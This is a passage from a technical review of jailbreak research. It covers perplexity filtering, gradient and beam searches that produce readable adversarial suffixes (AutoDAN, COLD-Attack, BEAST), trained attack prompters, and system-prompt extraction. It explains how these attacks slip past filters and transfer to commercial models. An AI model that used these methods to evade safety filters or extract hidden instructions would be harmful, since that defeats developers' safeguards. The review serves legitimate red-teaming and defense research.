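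Jain and colleagues call perplexity filtering alone heavy-handed and say that rejecting one in ten ordinary prompts would be untenable. They suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need further treatment, such as paraphrasing by another language model, which usually removes the suffix. In their tests, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates without a suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%. If the system paraphrased only flagged prompts, this loss would be limited to ordinary prompts flagged by mistake, which would get a slightly worse answer instead of a rejection.

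### Why token swapping has trouble with fluency

Jain and colleagues concluded that the available optimizer could not satisfy both terms of the adaptive loss. By contrast, they expected an optimizer to solve such a combined objective quickly in attacks on image models, where pixel values are continuous. Part of the difficulty comes from GCG's search method.

GCG changes one token at a time in a suffix of fixed length, but fluency depends on how the tokens fit together. Suppose a suffix contains "New York", and "Los Angeles" would be equally fluent and better for the attack. If each word is one token, changing one at a time first produces "Los York" or "New Angeles", both of which a language model assigns very low probability. GCG keeps the swap with the lowest total loss among those it has sampled, so it will usually change a different token and may never reach "Los Angeles".

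A swap near the start of the suffix is a further problem because it changes the probability of every later token. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that changing an early word can alter the meaning of a whole sentence, whereas changing one pixel hardly affects a picture. GCG has much more freedom when it minimizes only the attack loss, because the intermediate suffixes can be any kind of gibberish.

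GCG's usual starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks, may add to the problem. Alon and Kamfonas measured perplexities below 18 for prompts with this suffix, which shows that it is very predictable. Jain and colleagues used GCG's default settings. If those included the default suffix, the search began with a low perplexity loss, and almost any first swap would have increased it. A large α would then have rewarded leaving the suffix nearly unchanged, which might be one reason success fell so fast. Jain and colleagues did not test other starting texts.

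Their adaptive attack on the paraphrasing defense supports the view that fluency was the obstacle. GCG had to find an input that would make the paraphrasing model return a given ten-token gibberish suffix word for word. It succeeded with an input that was also gibberish. The same optimizer could therefore defeat a defense it was run against directly, when its text didn't have to be readable.

### What a failed attack can establish

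GCG's failure with a fluency term does not prove that a perplexity filter is secure, since another search method, a larger budget or a different starting text might still find a fluent prompt that works. The human-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas tested suggest that such prompts exist. They had ordinary perplexities and, according to their compiler, had worked on GPT-4. If that account is right, the combined objective has solutions that GCG failed to find.

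Jain and colleagues limited their claim to current optimizers because of what had happened with image models. Researchers had proposed many detectors for adversarial images, and attacks designed for those detectors had broken them, in some cases even when the attacker did not know the detector's parameters. Jain and colleagues wrote that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They added that better optimizers would make the security of language models more like that of computer vision.

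Jain and colleagues also argued that a defense can be useful without withstanding an attacker who knows everything. Companies can keep a filter's parameters secret. Someone who has all the parameters of an open model doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can remove its safety training by further training. GCG also already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as typical attacks on image models, and a filter that raises this further will deter some attackers. This is a reasonable case for using a filter, but it depends on fluent prompts still taking a lot of computation to find. It also depends on whether a prompt optimized against an open model and its filter works on a closed system, which they left as an open question.

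Later results justified the caution. In the 2024 paper *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, the task is to stop a model from writing the word "purple". The paper reports that a perplexity filter perfectly separated attacks from natural prompts until an adaptive attack lowered the attacks' perplexity well below that of the natural prompts. For jailbreaks, the first contrary result came a month after the adaptive test. Zhu and colleagues reported that AutoDAN, which writes its suffix from left to right, produced readable prompts that passed perplexity filters and still often succeeded.

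In a revision from August 2024 or later, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless repeated the original claim in a narrower form, that optimization could not achieve both low perplexity and a successful jailbreak, "at least for well-aligned models like the Llama-2 family". They cited the adaptive test of Jain and colleagues, but none of the five models in that paper's filter experiments was a Llama-2 model. Zhou and colleagues also reported that AutoDAN, with its original loss or with theirs, appeared to fail on Llama models, but they left those results out of the paper. The failure of one method, without published figures, only weakly supports a claim about optimization in general. In October 2024 Boreiko and colleagues reported an adaptive attack that worked on Llama-2-7B despite a windowed self-perplexity filter, although they had set the filter's threshold high enough to pass 99.9% of ordinary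 text.

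## AutoDAN and other searches for readable prompts, 2023 to 2024

Jain and colleagues added a fluency term to GCG's objective but kept its search, which swaps tokens in a suffix of fixed length. In October 2023, Zhu and colleagues introduced AutoDAN, which kept much the same objective but writes the suffix from left to right, so each new token only has to fit the tokens before it. In February 2024, *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues) moved the search into a continuous space and produced text only at the end, while BEAST (Sadasivan and colleagues) left out the fluency term and took its candidate tokens from the target model. AutoDAN, COLD-Attack and BEAST all found fairly readable suffixes that worked on Vicuna-7B, but they had more difficulty with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

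### How AutoDAN chooses a token

AutoDAN needs no handcrafted prompt to start from. For each position in the suffix, it picks a random token and improves on it in repeated steps. Running the target model on every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so each step has two passes. The first pass ranks the whole vocabulary by a rough score:

first-pass score = w₁ × attack gradient + log p(token | request + suffix so far)

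The attack gradient estimates how much each token would raise the log-probability of the wanted opening. The second part takes a single run of the model, which outputs probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. The 512 tokens with the highest scores form a shortlist. (The paper's pseudocode has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which would favor tokens that make the wanted opening less likely. The equation in its main text has the sign shown here.)

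The second pass runs the target model on each shortlisted token to get an exact score:

second-pass score = w₂ × log p(wanted opening | request + suffix so far + token) + log p(token | request + suffix so far)

AutoDAN then draws one of these tokens at random, favoring those with higher scores, so that different runs produce different suffixes. It repeats both passes until some token has ranked first twice, then appends the last token it drew and moves to the next position. This takes about four steps per token.

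The target model supplies all of these probabilities, so AutoDAN rewards low self-perplexity. Because the request is part of the context, the suffix has to read as a continuation of it.

Zhu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with GCG and with a version of GCG that has a perplexity penalty. That version applies the penalty only when it computes exact scores for the shortlisted tokens. This may be too late to make the prompt readable, because a shortlist chosen by the gradient alone often contains no readable token. When they removed the log-probability term from AutoDAN's first pass, the perplexity of its suffixes rose above 100. Removing the attack term from either pass brought the success rate close to zero.

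The two methods' fluency weights differ less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues set w₁ to 3 and w₂ to 100, so the new token's fluency has an equivalent weight of 0.01 in the second pass. They gave the GCG penalty a weight of 0.1. If that penalty averages over the 20 tokens of the suffix, as it did in the test by Jain and colleagues, each token has a weight of 0.005. A single token's fluency would then matter about as much in both methods, and most of the difference in readability would come from the search.

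### How the ranking adapts to context

In some places many words would read well, and in others only one would. Suppose an attacker wants the lentil soup recipe and the suffix has reached a point where three tokens, A, B and C, are worth considering. C helps the attack, which adds a bonus of 1.0 to its log-probability:

| Context | A | B | C | C with bonus | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
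| Many words fit, as after "soup with" | −2.0 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −1.3 | C |
| One word fits, as after "step by" | −0.05 | −6 | −7 | −6 | A |

Adding 1.0 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by 2.7. In the first row, A has a probability of 14% and C has 10%, so the bonus puts C ahead. In the second row, A has 95% and C has 0.1%, so the same bonus leaves A far ahead. With only these three candidates, AutoDAN's random draw would pick C about half the time in the first context and A more than 99% of the time in the second.

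The attack therefore has the most influence where it reduces readability least, though no rule identifies those places. In an illustration by Zhu and colleagues, adding the attack part replaced four of the five top-ranked tokens in a context with many readable options, but only one of the five in a context with few.

A large enough bonus still produces an unreadable token. The bonus is w₂ times the reduction in attack loss, so at w₂ = 100 a bonus of 1.0 comes from a reduction of only 0.01. A reduction of 0.07 would add 7 to C's score and put it ahead of A even in the second row. On Vicuna-7B, w₂ values between 50 and 100 worked well. Very small values rarely produced a successful attack, and very large ones produced unreadable text.

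### AutoDAN against a perplexity filter

For the main test, Zhu and colleagues optimized each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tried it on 25 others. They protected the target with a perplexity filter that scored prompts with Vicuna-13B. To set the threshold, they ran the filter on more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At 884, the filter flagged 10% of them.

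The table shows success rates on the 25 new requests before and after filtering, judged by string matching.

| Target model | Request alone | GCG | GCG with perplexity penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4% | 96% → 0% | 87% → 21% | 88% → 88% |
| Guanaco-7B | 28% | 96% → 0% | 87% → 70% | 89% → 89% |
| Pythia-12B | 84% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 79% | 96% → 96% |

On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, below the median of 126 for the user prompts. GCG's suffixes averaged 1,143 with the penalty and about 288,000 without it. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%.

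Some features of the test favored AutoDAN. The scoring model, Vicuna-13B, is a larger version of Vicuna-7B, whose probabilities AutoDAN had used to choose its tokens. This doesn't explain the whole result, because suffixes optimized on Guanaco and Pythia had average perplexities of only 42 and 63 under the same scoring model. The filter also scored each suffix with the request as context, which makes a natural continuation more predictable than it would be alone.

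The filter scored only the suffix, so the words of the request could not lower the perplexity score. But it averaged over the whole suffix, which can exceed 200 tokens in AutoDAN, so it could have missed an improbable stretch of ten tokens. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no perplexity filter can effectively defend against AutoDAN, but these results support that conclusion only for filters that average over a whole suffix.

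The sample was also small. Each figure averages five runs, and each run produced one suffix for all the requests. Whether a prompt passes the filter depends mostly on its suffix, so the 21% for GCG with a penalty probably reflects only one or two suffixes that passed. AutoDAN's advantage on Vicuna-7B is still large enough to be convincing, but its exact size is uncertain.

Pythia-12B complied with 84% of the requests without any attack, so the suffixes had little refusal to overcome. Guanaco-7B complied with 28% and Vicuna-7B with 4%, which makes Vicuna-7B the strictest test of the three.

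### New requests and other models

Zhu and colleagues also optimized suffixes on a single request and tried them on 25 others. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 78% of the new requests, GCG on 44% and GCG with a penalty on 34%. They took this as a sign that readable suffixes generalize better when optimized on few requests.

The results on the other two targets do not clearly support this. On Guanaco, AutoDAN reached 69% and GCG with a penalty reached 70%, while plain GCG reached 58%. On Pythia, plain GCG did best with 89%, and AutoDAN reached 82%, slightly less than the 84% for requests with no suffix.

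The evidence for transfer between models is stronger. Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes only on Vicuna-7B, then sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service. Azure screens prompts and answers for harmful content, so an attack had to get past both screens as well as the model's own training. AutoDAN succeeded on 59% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 13% and 0% for GCG, and 9% and 5% for GCG with a penalty.

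Adding a perplexity filter in front of the service did not change AutoDAN's success rates, because all its prompts passed. The filter blocked every GCG prompt. When GCG was run with a penalty, a third of its prompts passed, but those succeeded on only 8% of requests to GPT-3.5 and none to GPT-4.

The suffixes used tactics similar to those in handwritten jailbreaks. Some moved the request into a fictional setting, asked for an answer in another language or treated the request as a programming exercise. Others gave detailed formatting instructions. AutoDAN had no examples of these tactics, but such text is a likely continuation of a request, so a search among likely continuations may well find it.

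The same search also works with other targets. In one test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the desired opening with the first 16 tokens of a chatbot's confidential system prompt, and AutoDAN generated a complete user message instead of a suffix. On system prompts not used in the search, the message extracted a close match from Vicuna-7B 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a plain request to repeat the instructions.

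### What string matching counted as success

Zhu and colleagues checked their judge by labeling 600 answers to AutoDAN prompts by hand, 200 from each of three models. They gave half a point to answers that were hard to classify. String matching reported higher success rates than the human labels on every model:

| Answering model | String matching | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.0% | 85.8% |
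| GPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 23.5% | 10.5% |

Zhu and colleagues call string matching a reasonable low-cost method. That is fair for Vicuna-7B, where the error was small relative to the success rate, but on GPT-4 it gave a success rate more than twice the one from human evaluation. They suggest that more capable models often start by going along with a request and then shift to a harmless answer, which contains no stock refusal phrase. The 29% transfer rate to GPT-4 came from string matching, so the true rate was probably much lower.

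### AutoDAN on Llama-2

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoDAN succeeded more often when its suffixes were less readable. Zhu and colleagues optimized each suffix on a single request, left the system prompt empty and used GPT-4 as the judge. With the usual w₂ of 100, AutoDAN succeeded on 9% of the requests it was optimized on and 11% of new ones, with an average suffix perplexity of 225. Raising w₂ to 150 increased success to 31% and 35%, but the average perplexity rose to 769, with a standard deviation of 576. This average is just below the threshold of 884 from the main test, so many of these suffixes would probably have failed the filter.

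GCG succeeded on 33% of the requests it was optimized on and 12% of new ones, so AutoDAN at the higher weight generalized better here. But the standard deviation reported for the 33% matches one success in three runs, so that figure may rest on very little evidence. GCG with a penalty never succeeded.

AutoDAN gave worse results on Llama-2 when it optimized a prompt on several requests at once than on one, the opposite of what one would expect. Zhu and colleagues suspected a problem in their implementation, so these results may understate what AutoDAN can do.

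### COLD-Attack: fluency as an energy

COLD-Attack adapts COLD, a 2022 method for generating text that has to meet several requirements at once. Each requirement becomes an energy, a number that is lower the better the text meets the requirement. To find a readable suffix, Guo, Yu and colleagues minimize a weighted sum:

energy = 100 × attack loss + 1 × fluency term + 100 × refusal-phrase term

The refusal-phrase term discourages suffixes that themselves contain phrases such as "I cannot".

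The suffix has 20 positions, and during the search each holds a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores translate into probabilities, so a position can be a mixture of tokens, as in GBDA. For each position, the fluency term compares these probabilities with what a language model predicts there:

fluency term = −Σ p_model(token | earlier tokens) × log p_position(token), summed over all tokens and positions

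This differs from the usual negative log-probability of the text. Suppose the language model gives "carrots" a probability of 0.6 and "garlic" 0.4. A position with the same probabilities contributes 0.67 to the fluency term. A position that puts 0.99 on "carrots" and 0.01 on "garlic" contributes 1.85, even though "carrots" is the likelier word. The term is therefore lower when a position keeps every plausible word available, so the attack loss can still influence which one is chosen.

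The search uses Langevin dynamics, which moves all the scores a short way down the energy gradient at every step and adds random noise. Guo, Yu and colleagues used 2,000 steps and reduced the noise as the search went on. The early noise helps the search escape poor solutions. Because all positions change together, the search can move from "New York" to "Los Angeles" without first accepting "Los York".

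After the search, the program turns the scores into text from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's most likely next tokens given the text so far and picks the one with the highest score from the search. COLD-Attack therefore combines a fluency term with a restricted choice of tokens. Guo, Yu and colleagues write that without this decoding step the text is typically not fluent, so the low perplexity of their suffixes cannot be attributed to the fluency term alone.

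After decoding, the finished text may also have a higher attack loss than the mixtures the search optimized. If the token that would help the attack most is not on the language model's list, the program has to use another.

### COLD-Attack's results

Guo, Yu and colleagues tested COLD-Attack on 50 AdvBench requests, with a new search for each request and no system prompt. GPT-4 judged that it succeeded on 86% of requests to Vicuna-7B, 84% to Guanaco-7B and 90% to Mistral-7B. AutoDAN succeeded on 84%, 80% and 84%, respectively. These differences amount to only one, two and three requests, so the test does not show that COLD-Attack is stronger.

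The differences in fluency and speed are clearer. The average perplexity of COLD-Attack's prompts was between 26 and 33 on the three models, while AutoDAN's was between 33 and 80. On Vicuna-7B, COLD-Attack took 16 minutes per request on one GPU, while GCG took more than two and a half hours and AutoDAN almost six.

These perplexities are not comparable with those in the AutoDAN paper. Plain GCG averaged 822 on Vicuna-7B in this test but about 288,000 in that paper. One possible reason is that GCG stopped early in this test, as soon as the model's answer contained no refusal phrase. Its suffixes may therefore still have contained many of the exclamation marks it starts with, which are highly predictable.

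Most of COLD-Attack's prompts passed a whole-prompt perplexity filter with a threshold of 60, which is strict given that some AdvBench requests score above 100 without any suffix. Guo, Yu and colleagues did not test a windowed filter. When they raised the fluency weight on Llama-2 from 0.1 to 1, 10 and 100, the success rate fell noticeably, as expected if the fluency term competes with the attack loss.

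The same framework can rewrite a request instead of adding to it, which leaves no suffix to detect or remove. An energy term for similarity of meaning replaces the refusal-phrase term. GPT-4 classified 74% to 90% of these attacks as successful, depending on the target model, compared with 4% to 24% for requests that GPT-4 had only paraphrased. But the similarity energy compares the average embeddings of the two texts, which ignore word order, so a rewritten request can score well even if its meaning has changed.

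### Llama-2 and the system prompt

On Llama-2-7B-Chat without a system prompt, COLD-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests by string matching and 66% by the GPT-4 judge. AutoDAN's success rates were about the same, though its prompts had a perplexity of 152 compared with COLD-Attack's 25. After the paper was accepted, users of the public code pointed out that system prompts might matter, and Guo, Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-2's default prompt, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. COLD-Attack's success rate fell to 70% by string matching and 38% by the GPT-4 judge. AutoDAN's fell from 68% to 18% by the GPT-4 judge, although its rate by string matching was still 76%.

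The system prompt had mixed effects elsewhere. On Mistral-7B, COLD-Attack's success rate rose from 92% to 98% when measured by string matching but fell from 90% to 64% when GPT-4 judged the responses. Vicuna-7B's default prompt, which says only that the assistant is helpful, detailed and polite, made little difference to the success rate as judged by GPT-4.

Guo, Yu and colleagues suspect that the competing energies cause the drop. GCG brought its attack loss close to zero even with Llama-2's system prompt, while COLD-Attack's loss stayed much higher even without one. They suggest that an attack may need a very low loss to succeed when a system prompt is present, and that combining COLD-Attack with a GCG-like decoding step might achieve this.

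The way successes were counted could explain why AutoDAN's 68% without a system prompt is higher than the 9% and 31% in its own paper. Guo, Yu and colleagues generated eight suffixes for each request and selected one answer, for both AutoDAN and COLD-Attack. If a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 53% of the time. If a single attempt succeeds 31% of the time, that figure rises to 95%. The published 68% lies between the two.

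### BEAST: likely tokens without a fluency term

BEAST builds suffixes by beam search. It starts with k partial suffixes and extends each with k different next tokens, sampled according to the target model's probabilities, which gives k × k longer candidates. It then computes the attack loss of each candidate and keeps the k with the lowest loss. Sadasivan and colleagues repeated this until the suffixes had 40 tokens, then used the one with the lowest attack loss found at any length.

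The method needs only the target model's output probabilities, not its gradients, so it is a gray-box attack in the sense of Paulus and colleagues. With k = 15, it scores 225 candidates per step and about 9,000 in total, compared with 256,000 in total for GCG at its usual settings.

The value of k also affects readability, because the k tokens must all be different. In the "step by" example, where one token has a probability of 95%, a draw of 15 tokens must include at least 14 improbable ones. BEAST then ranks the candidates by attack loss alone, so candidate C, with a log-probability of −7, beats A even if it lowers the attack loss only slightly more. AutoDAN would rank C first only with a bonus of almost 7. Restricting the search to sampled tokens therefore does little for readability where only one word fits, though it works well where many do. The suffixes in the paper accordingly mix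 readable phrases with broken words and stray fragments.

A larger k makes BEAST succeed more often, but it also makes the attack slower and its text less readable. On Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded 66% of the time in ten seconds with k = 3, and 98% of the time in under three minutes with k = 15. With a limit of one minute per request on a single GPU, BEAST succeeded on 89% of 100 AdvBench requests and AutoDAN on 20%. AutoDAN normally takes more than an hour per request, so this comparison mainly reflects speed.

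Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of five answers contained no refusal phrase. This rule is generous, but human raters agreed with it on Vicuna-7B, where they judged 96% of a sample of 50 attacks successful. On weakly protected models, the rule leaves an attack almost no room to raise the success rate. On Guanaco-7B, 93% of requests already counted as successful without any suffix, compared with 28% in the AutoDAN test.

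BEAST can also search for a single suffix to use with many requests. It adds up the target model's next-token scores across all the requests and draws candidates from the combined distribution. Suffixes built using ten requests succeeded on 84% of 80 new requests with Vicuna-7B and 68% with Vicuna-13B.

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested BEAST against a plain perplexity filter, with the threshold set at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request. The filter reduced BEAST's one-minute success rate on Vicuna-7B from 89% to 70%. With two minutes per request, success rose to 96% without the filter but stayed at 70% with it. This would be expected if BEAST used the extra time for a larger k, since the additional successes would come from less readable suffixes.

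The same perplexity filter reduced AutoDAN's two-minute success rate from 32% to 20%, although the filter in AutoDAN's own paper had not lowered its success rate. The two filters had different thresholds, and two minutes may be too short for AutoDAN to find its most readable suffixes.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, BEAST succeeded on only 9% of requests in one minute and 12% in two, which Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. AutoDAN succeeded on 0% and 4% in the same times. BEAST can only use tokens that Llama-2 generates, and these may rarely lead away from a refusal. The short time limits could also explain the low success rates, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

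## Language models that write the attack prompt, 2022 onward

AutoDAN, COLD-Attack and BEAST run a new search for each suffix. A learned prompter is a language model trained to write adversarial prompts for a target model. Once trained, it produces each prompt by ordinary text generation, which takes seconds.

The prompter's fluency can come from three sources. The prompter usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it writes readable text before further training. The training objective can include a term that rewards likely text. If the training includes example attack prompts, the prompter also learns to imitate their style. Most systems combine at least two of these sources, so it is hard to tell which one keeps the prompts readable.

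### Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty

In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used a language model to write questions that made a chatbot give offensive replies. Red teaming means searching a system for failures so that developers can fix them before release. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions because users might ask them. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, wrote both the questions and the chatbot's replies, and a classifier decided which replies were offensive.

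Gopher needed no training to write fluent questions. When it continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone, 3.7% of its questions drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned it on the successful ones, which raised the rate to 8.7%. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, in this case questions with offensive replies. The training minimized a weighted sum:

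loss = (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss + α × KL penalty

The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the prompter's token probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started from. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a penalty as common practice for avoiding gibberish. Perez and colleagues gave a different reason, which was to stop the prompter from settling on a single high-reward question. In its usual form, the penalty does both:

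KL penalty = average of −log p_start(prompt) over the prompter's own prompts − entropy of the prompter

The first part is a fluency term that uses the starting model to score prompts. The entropy measures how widely the prompter spreads its probability over different prompts. Suppose the starting model gives each of 100 short questions a probability of one in a million. A prompter that always asks the same question has a penalty of 13.8, while one that chooses evenly among all 100 has a penalty of 9.2, although every question is equally fluent. A prompter that always writes one gibberish string with a probability of 10^-40 under the starting model has a penalty of 92. The penalty is therefore much smaller for repetition than for gibberish, so one would expect a weaker penalty to reduce diversity before readability.

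The results fit this expectation. The last column shows the share of three-word sequences in the questions that were unique, a measure of diversity.

| Training | Offensive replies | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |

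At the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most of the published samples still read like ordinary questions, such as "If you were invisible, how would you get into my office?" A few are confused, such as "If you can be invisible and be invisible, would you be invincible?" These samples are the main evidence on readability, because the results table has four measures of diversity but no perplexity. Perez and colleagues tried only the three weights shown, so their results do not show how weak the penalty must be before the text becomes incoherent.

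Readability and diversity can also fail together. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), a prompter trained without a diversity reward collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, including "would you would would you would you". *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that methods with a KL penalty often lost diversity, and that later work added an entropy reward and a separate gibberish penalty. The reward needs the penalty because a prompter can also earn a reward for variety by writing varied nonsense.

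### AdvPrompter: objective and training

Perez and colleagues accepted any question that drew an offensive reply. AdvPrompter, which Paulus and colleagues developed at Meta, instead takes a specific request and writes a suffix for it. It might add "as part of a cookery course" to a request for a lentil soup recipe. Its objective is the weighted sum attack loss + λ × fluency term, where a fixed copy of Llama-2-7B without chat training scores fluency. The prompter starts as a copy of the same model, so at first the text it is likely to write also scores well on fluency.

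Training alternates between two steps:

1. A search looks for a better suffix for each training request than the prompter would write itself. It builds the suffix token by token, with candidates drawn from the prompter's own distribution, and ranks the results by the combined objective.
2. Fine-tuning makes the prompter more likely to write the suffixes that the search found.

As the prompter improves, it supplies better candidates to the next search, which then produces better training examples. The program also stores the most successful suffixes and reuses them. Early in training, the search finds worse suffixes than AutoDAN, but later its suffixes are as good or better. The search evaluates 48 candidates for each next token, compared with about 2,000 for AutoDAN, and needs only the target model's output probabilities.

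In theory, the first step has a second fluency term, which penalizes suffixes that are unlikely under the current prompter. The search applies this term only indirectly, by drawing candidates from the prompter. This keeps the examples close to what the prompter can already write, so it can learn them easily.

Paulus and colleagues report puzzling values of λ: 100 for most targets and 150 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With a weight of 100 on the fluency term, halving the probability of one suffix token would add 69 to the objective, while raising the wanted opening's probability from one in a million to certainty would subtract at most 13.8. The attack loss would have almost no influence, yet the trained prompter clearly attacks better than chance. The values make more sense if they multiply the attack loss, as the weight of 100 in AutoDAN does. That would also explain why Llama-2, the most resistant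 target, has the larger value and the less fluent suffixes. Paulus and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy, so the published λ is a poor guide to how strongly AdvPrompter rewards fluency.

### Why reinforcement learning failed for AdvPrompter

Paulus and colleagues first considered more direct ways of training the prompter. Gradient descent through the generated text is unstable because a small change to the prompter can alter an early token, which changes the context for every later one. Fine-tuning on a finished suffix avoids this because the earlier tokens stay fixed while the prompter learns the next one.

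They also tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method that adjusts the model directly according to the rewards of its outputs. The reward was based on the attack loss, and a KL penalty limited drift. PPO found a working suffix for a single request, but on the full training set it reduced the attack loss much less than the alternating method did, and the attack success rate did not improve.

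Paulus and colleagues suggest two reasons: the prompter has about 32,000 tokens to choose from at each position, and only a small share of suffixes succeed, so it learns little from most attempts. Perez and colleagues had an easier problem because any offensive reply counted as a success, and 8.7% of their prompter's questions succeeded before reinforcement learning began. AdvPrompter explores suffixes with a search and trains the prompter to imitate the complete examples the search finds.

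### AdvPrompter's success rates and perplexity

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter on 60% of the AdvBench requests, tested it on another 20%, and used string matching to judge success. The table compares its success rates on the test requests, with one try and with ten, to those of AutoDAN suffixes optimized to work on many requests.

| Target model | AdvPrompter, 1 / 10 tries | AdvPrompter perplexity | AutoDAN, 1 / 10 tries | AutoDAN perplexity |
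|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% / 87.5% | 12 | 63.2% / 84.9% | 76 |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% / 67.5% | 16 | 23.1% / 78.4% | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% / 96.1% | 42 | 51.9% / 86.5% | 57 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0% / 7.7% | 87 | 1.0% / 2.1% | 374 |

AdvPrompter's suffixes had lower perplexity than AutoDAN's on every target, and GCG's had perplexities of around 100,000. But on Vicuna-7B, a single AutoDAN suffix worked almost twice as often as a single AdvPrompter suffix. With ten tries, AdvPrompter succeeded more often than both AutoDAN and GCG on three of the six targets in the paper and tied with them on a fourth.

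The perplexities favor AdvPrompter somewhat, because Paulus and colleagues measured them with the same Llama-2 base model they used to initialize the prompter and compute the fluency term. They did not test the prompts against a perplexity filter.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, training the prompter first on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B raised its success rate with ten tries from 7.7% to 46.1%. However, its text became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 87 to 159.

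A fluent suffix can also change what the request means. In one published example, the suffix turned a request for help with bullying into a request for phrases that would help people recognize it. The target model gave harmless advice, and string matching counted this as a success. When the StrongREJECT judge was used instead of string matching, AdvPrompter's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 33.4% to 22.7% for one try and from 87.5% to 72.8% for ten.

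Paulus and colleagues write that changing the judge did not change the relative order of the methods. This is true for ten tries, but not for one try on Mistral-7B, where AdvPrompter led GCG under string matching (54.3% to 46.2%) and trailed it under StrongREJECT (35.1% to 41.4%).

### Speed, transfer and safety training

A trained AdvPrompter writes a suffix in one or two seconds. GCG and AutoDAN took more than 20 minutes to optimize a suffix for a single request and about six hours for one meant to work on many. Training AdvPrompter against a target of about seven billion parameters took around 16 hours on two GPUs. If the times are for comparable hardware, an attacker would have to write roughly 45 individual suffixes before AdvPrompter saved time overall. Because extra tries take so little time once AdvPrompter is trained, the ten-try results are more relevant for it than for GCG or AutoDAN.

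To test transfer, Paulus and colleagues trained prompters against Vicuna-13B and sent their prompts to other models. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, AdvPrompter outperformed both GCG and AutoDAN with one try, and by a wider margin with ten. Llama-2 remained the hardest target. Paulus and colleagues attribute AdvPrompter's advantage to suffixes that fit each new request, whereas GCG and AutoDAN had to reuse one suffix for all requests.

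AdvPrompter's speed also makes it useful for defense. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two target models and fine-tuned the models to refuse them. The attack's success rate within six tries fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral-7B. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by no more than 0.3 points, but that test does not measure whether the models refuse harmless requests more often.

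These low rates apply to the prompter that supplied the training data. When Paulus and colleagues trained the prompter further against the hardened models, its attacks succeeded about a third as often as they had against the original models. Training on fluent prompts therefore made new attacks harder to find but did not prevent them. The experiment used only AdvPrompter's attacks, so it does not show how much the training protects against other methods.

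### GFlowNet red teaming: fluency inside the reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming and safety tuning*, tried to avoid the collapse that reinforcement learning had caused. They trained the prompter as a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a model that learns to produce outputs with probability proportional to their reward. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the prompter should write it twice as often, so it has to learn many good prompts instead of only the best. The logarithm of the reward is a weighted sum:

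log reward = (1/β) × average log p(reply is toxic) + (1/γ) × log p_ref(prompt)

The first probability comes from a toxicity classifier, and the second comes from a fixed copy of the pretrained model that the prompter starts from. A smaller β gives toxicity more influence, and a smaller γ gives fluency more influence. Lee and colleagues include the fluency term because filters can easily block unnatural prompts.

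The reward closely resembles the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the penalty has weight λ, the best possible prompter writes each prompt with probability proportional to p_ref(prompt) × exp(reward/λ), so in theory it also covers many prompts. Lee and colleagues object that most reinforcement-learning algorithms still concentrate on a few high-reward outputs. The main change is therefore in how the prompter learns, while the preference for likely text is much the same.

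The likelihood term is also a rough measure of readability. Lee and colleagues give three examples that are all grammatical and score almost perfectly for toxicity. The shortest, at ten words, has a fluency score of −26, while the other two, at 16 and 17 words, score −88 and −83. Longer prompts usually get lower scores because the score adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens. Length explains only part of the gap here, since the two longer prompts also score about twice as badly per word. The reference model also penalizes unusual topics and phrasing, even in readable text.

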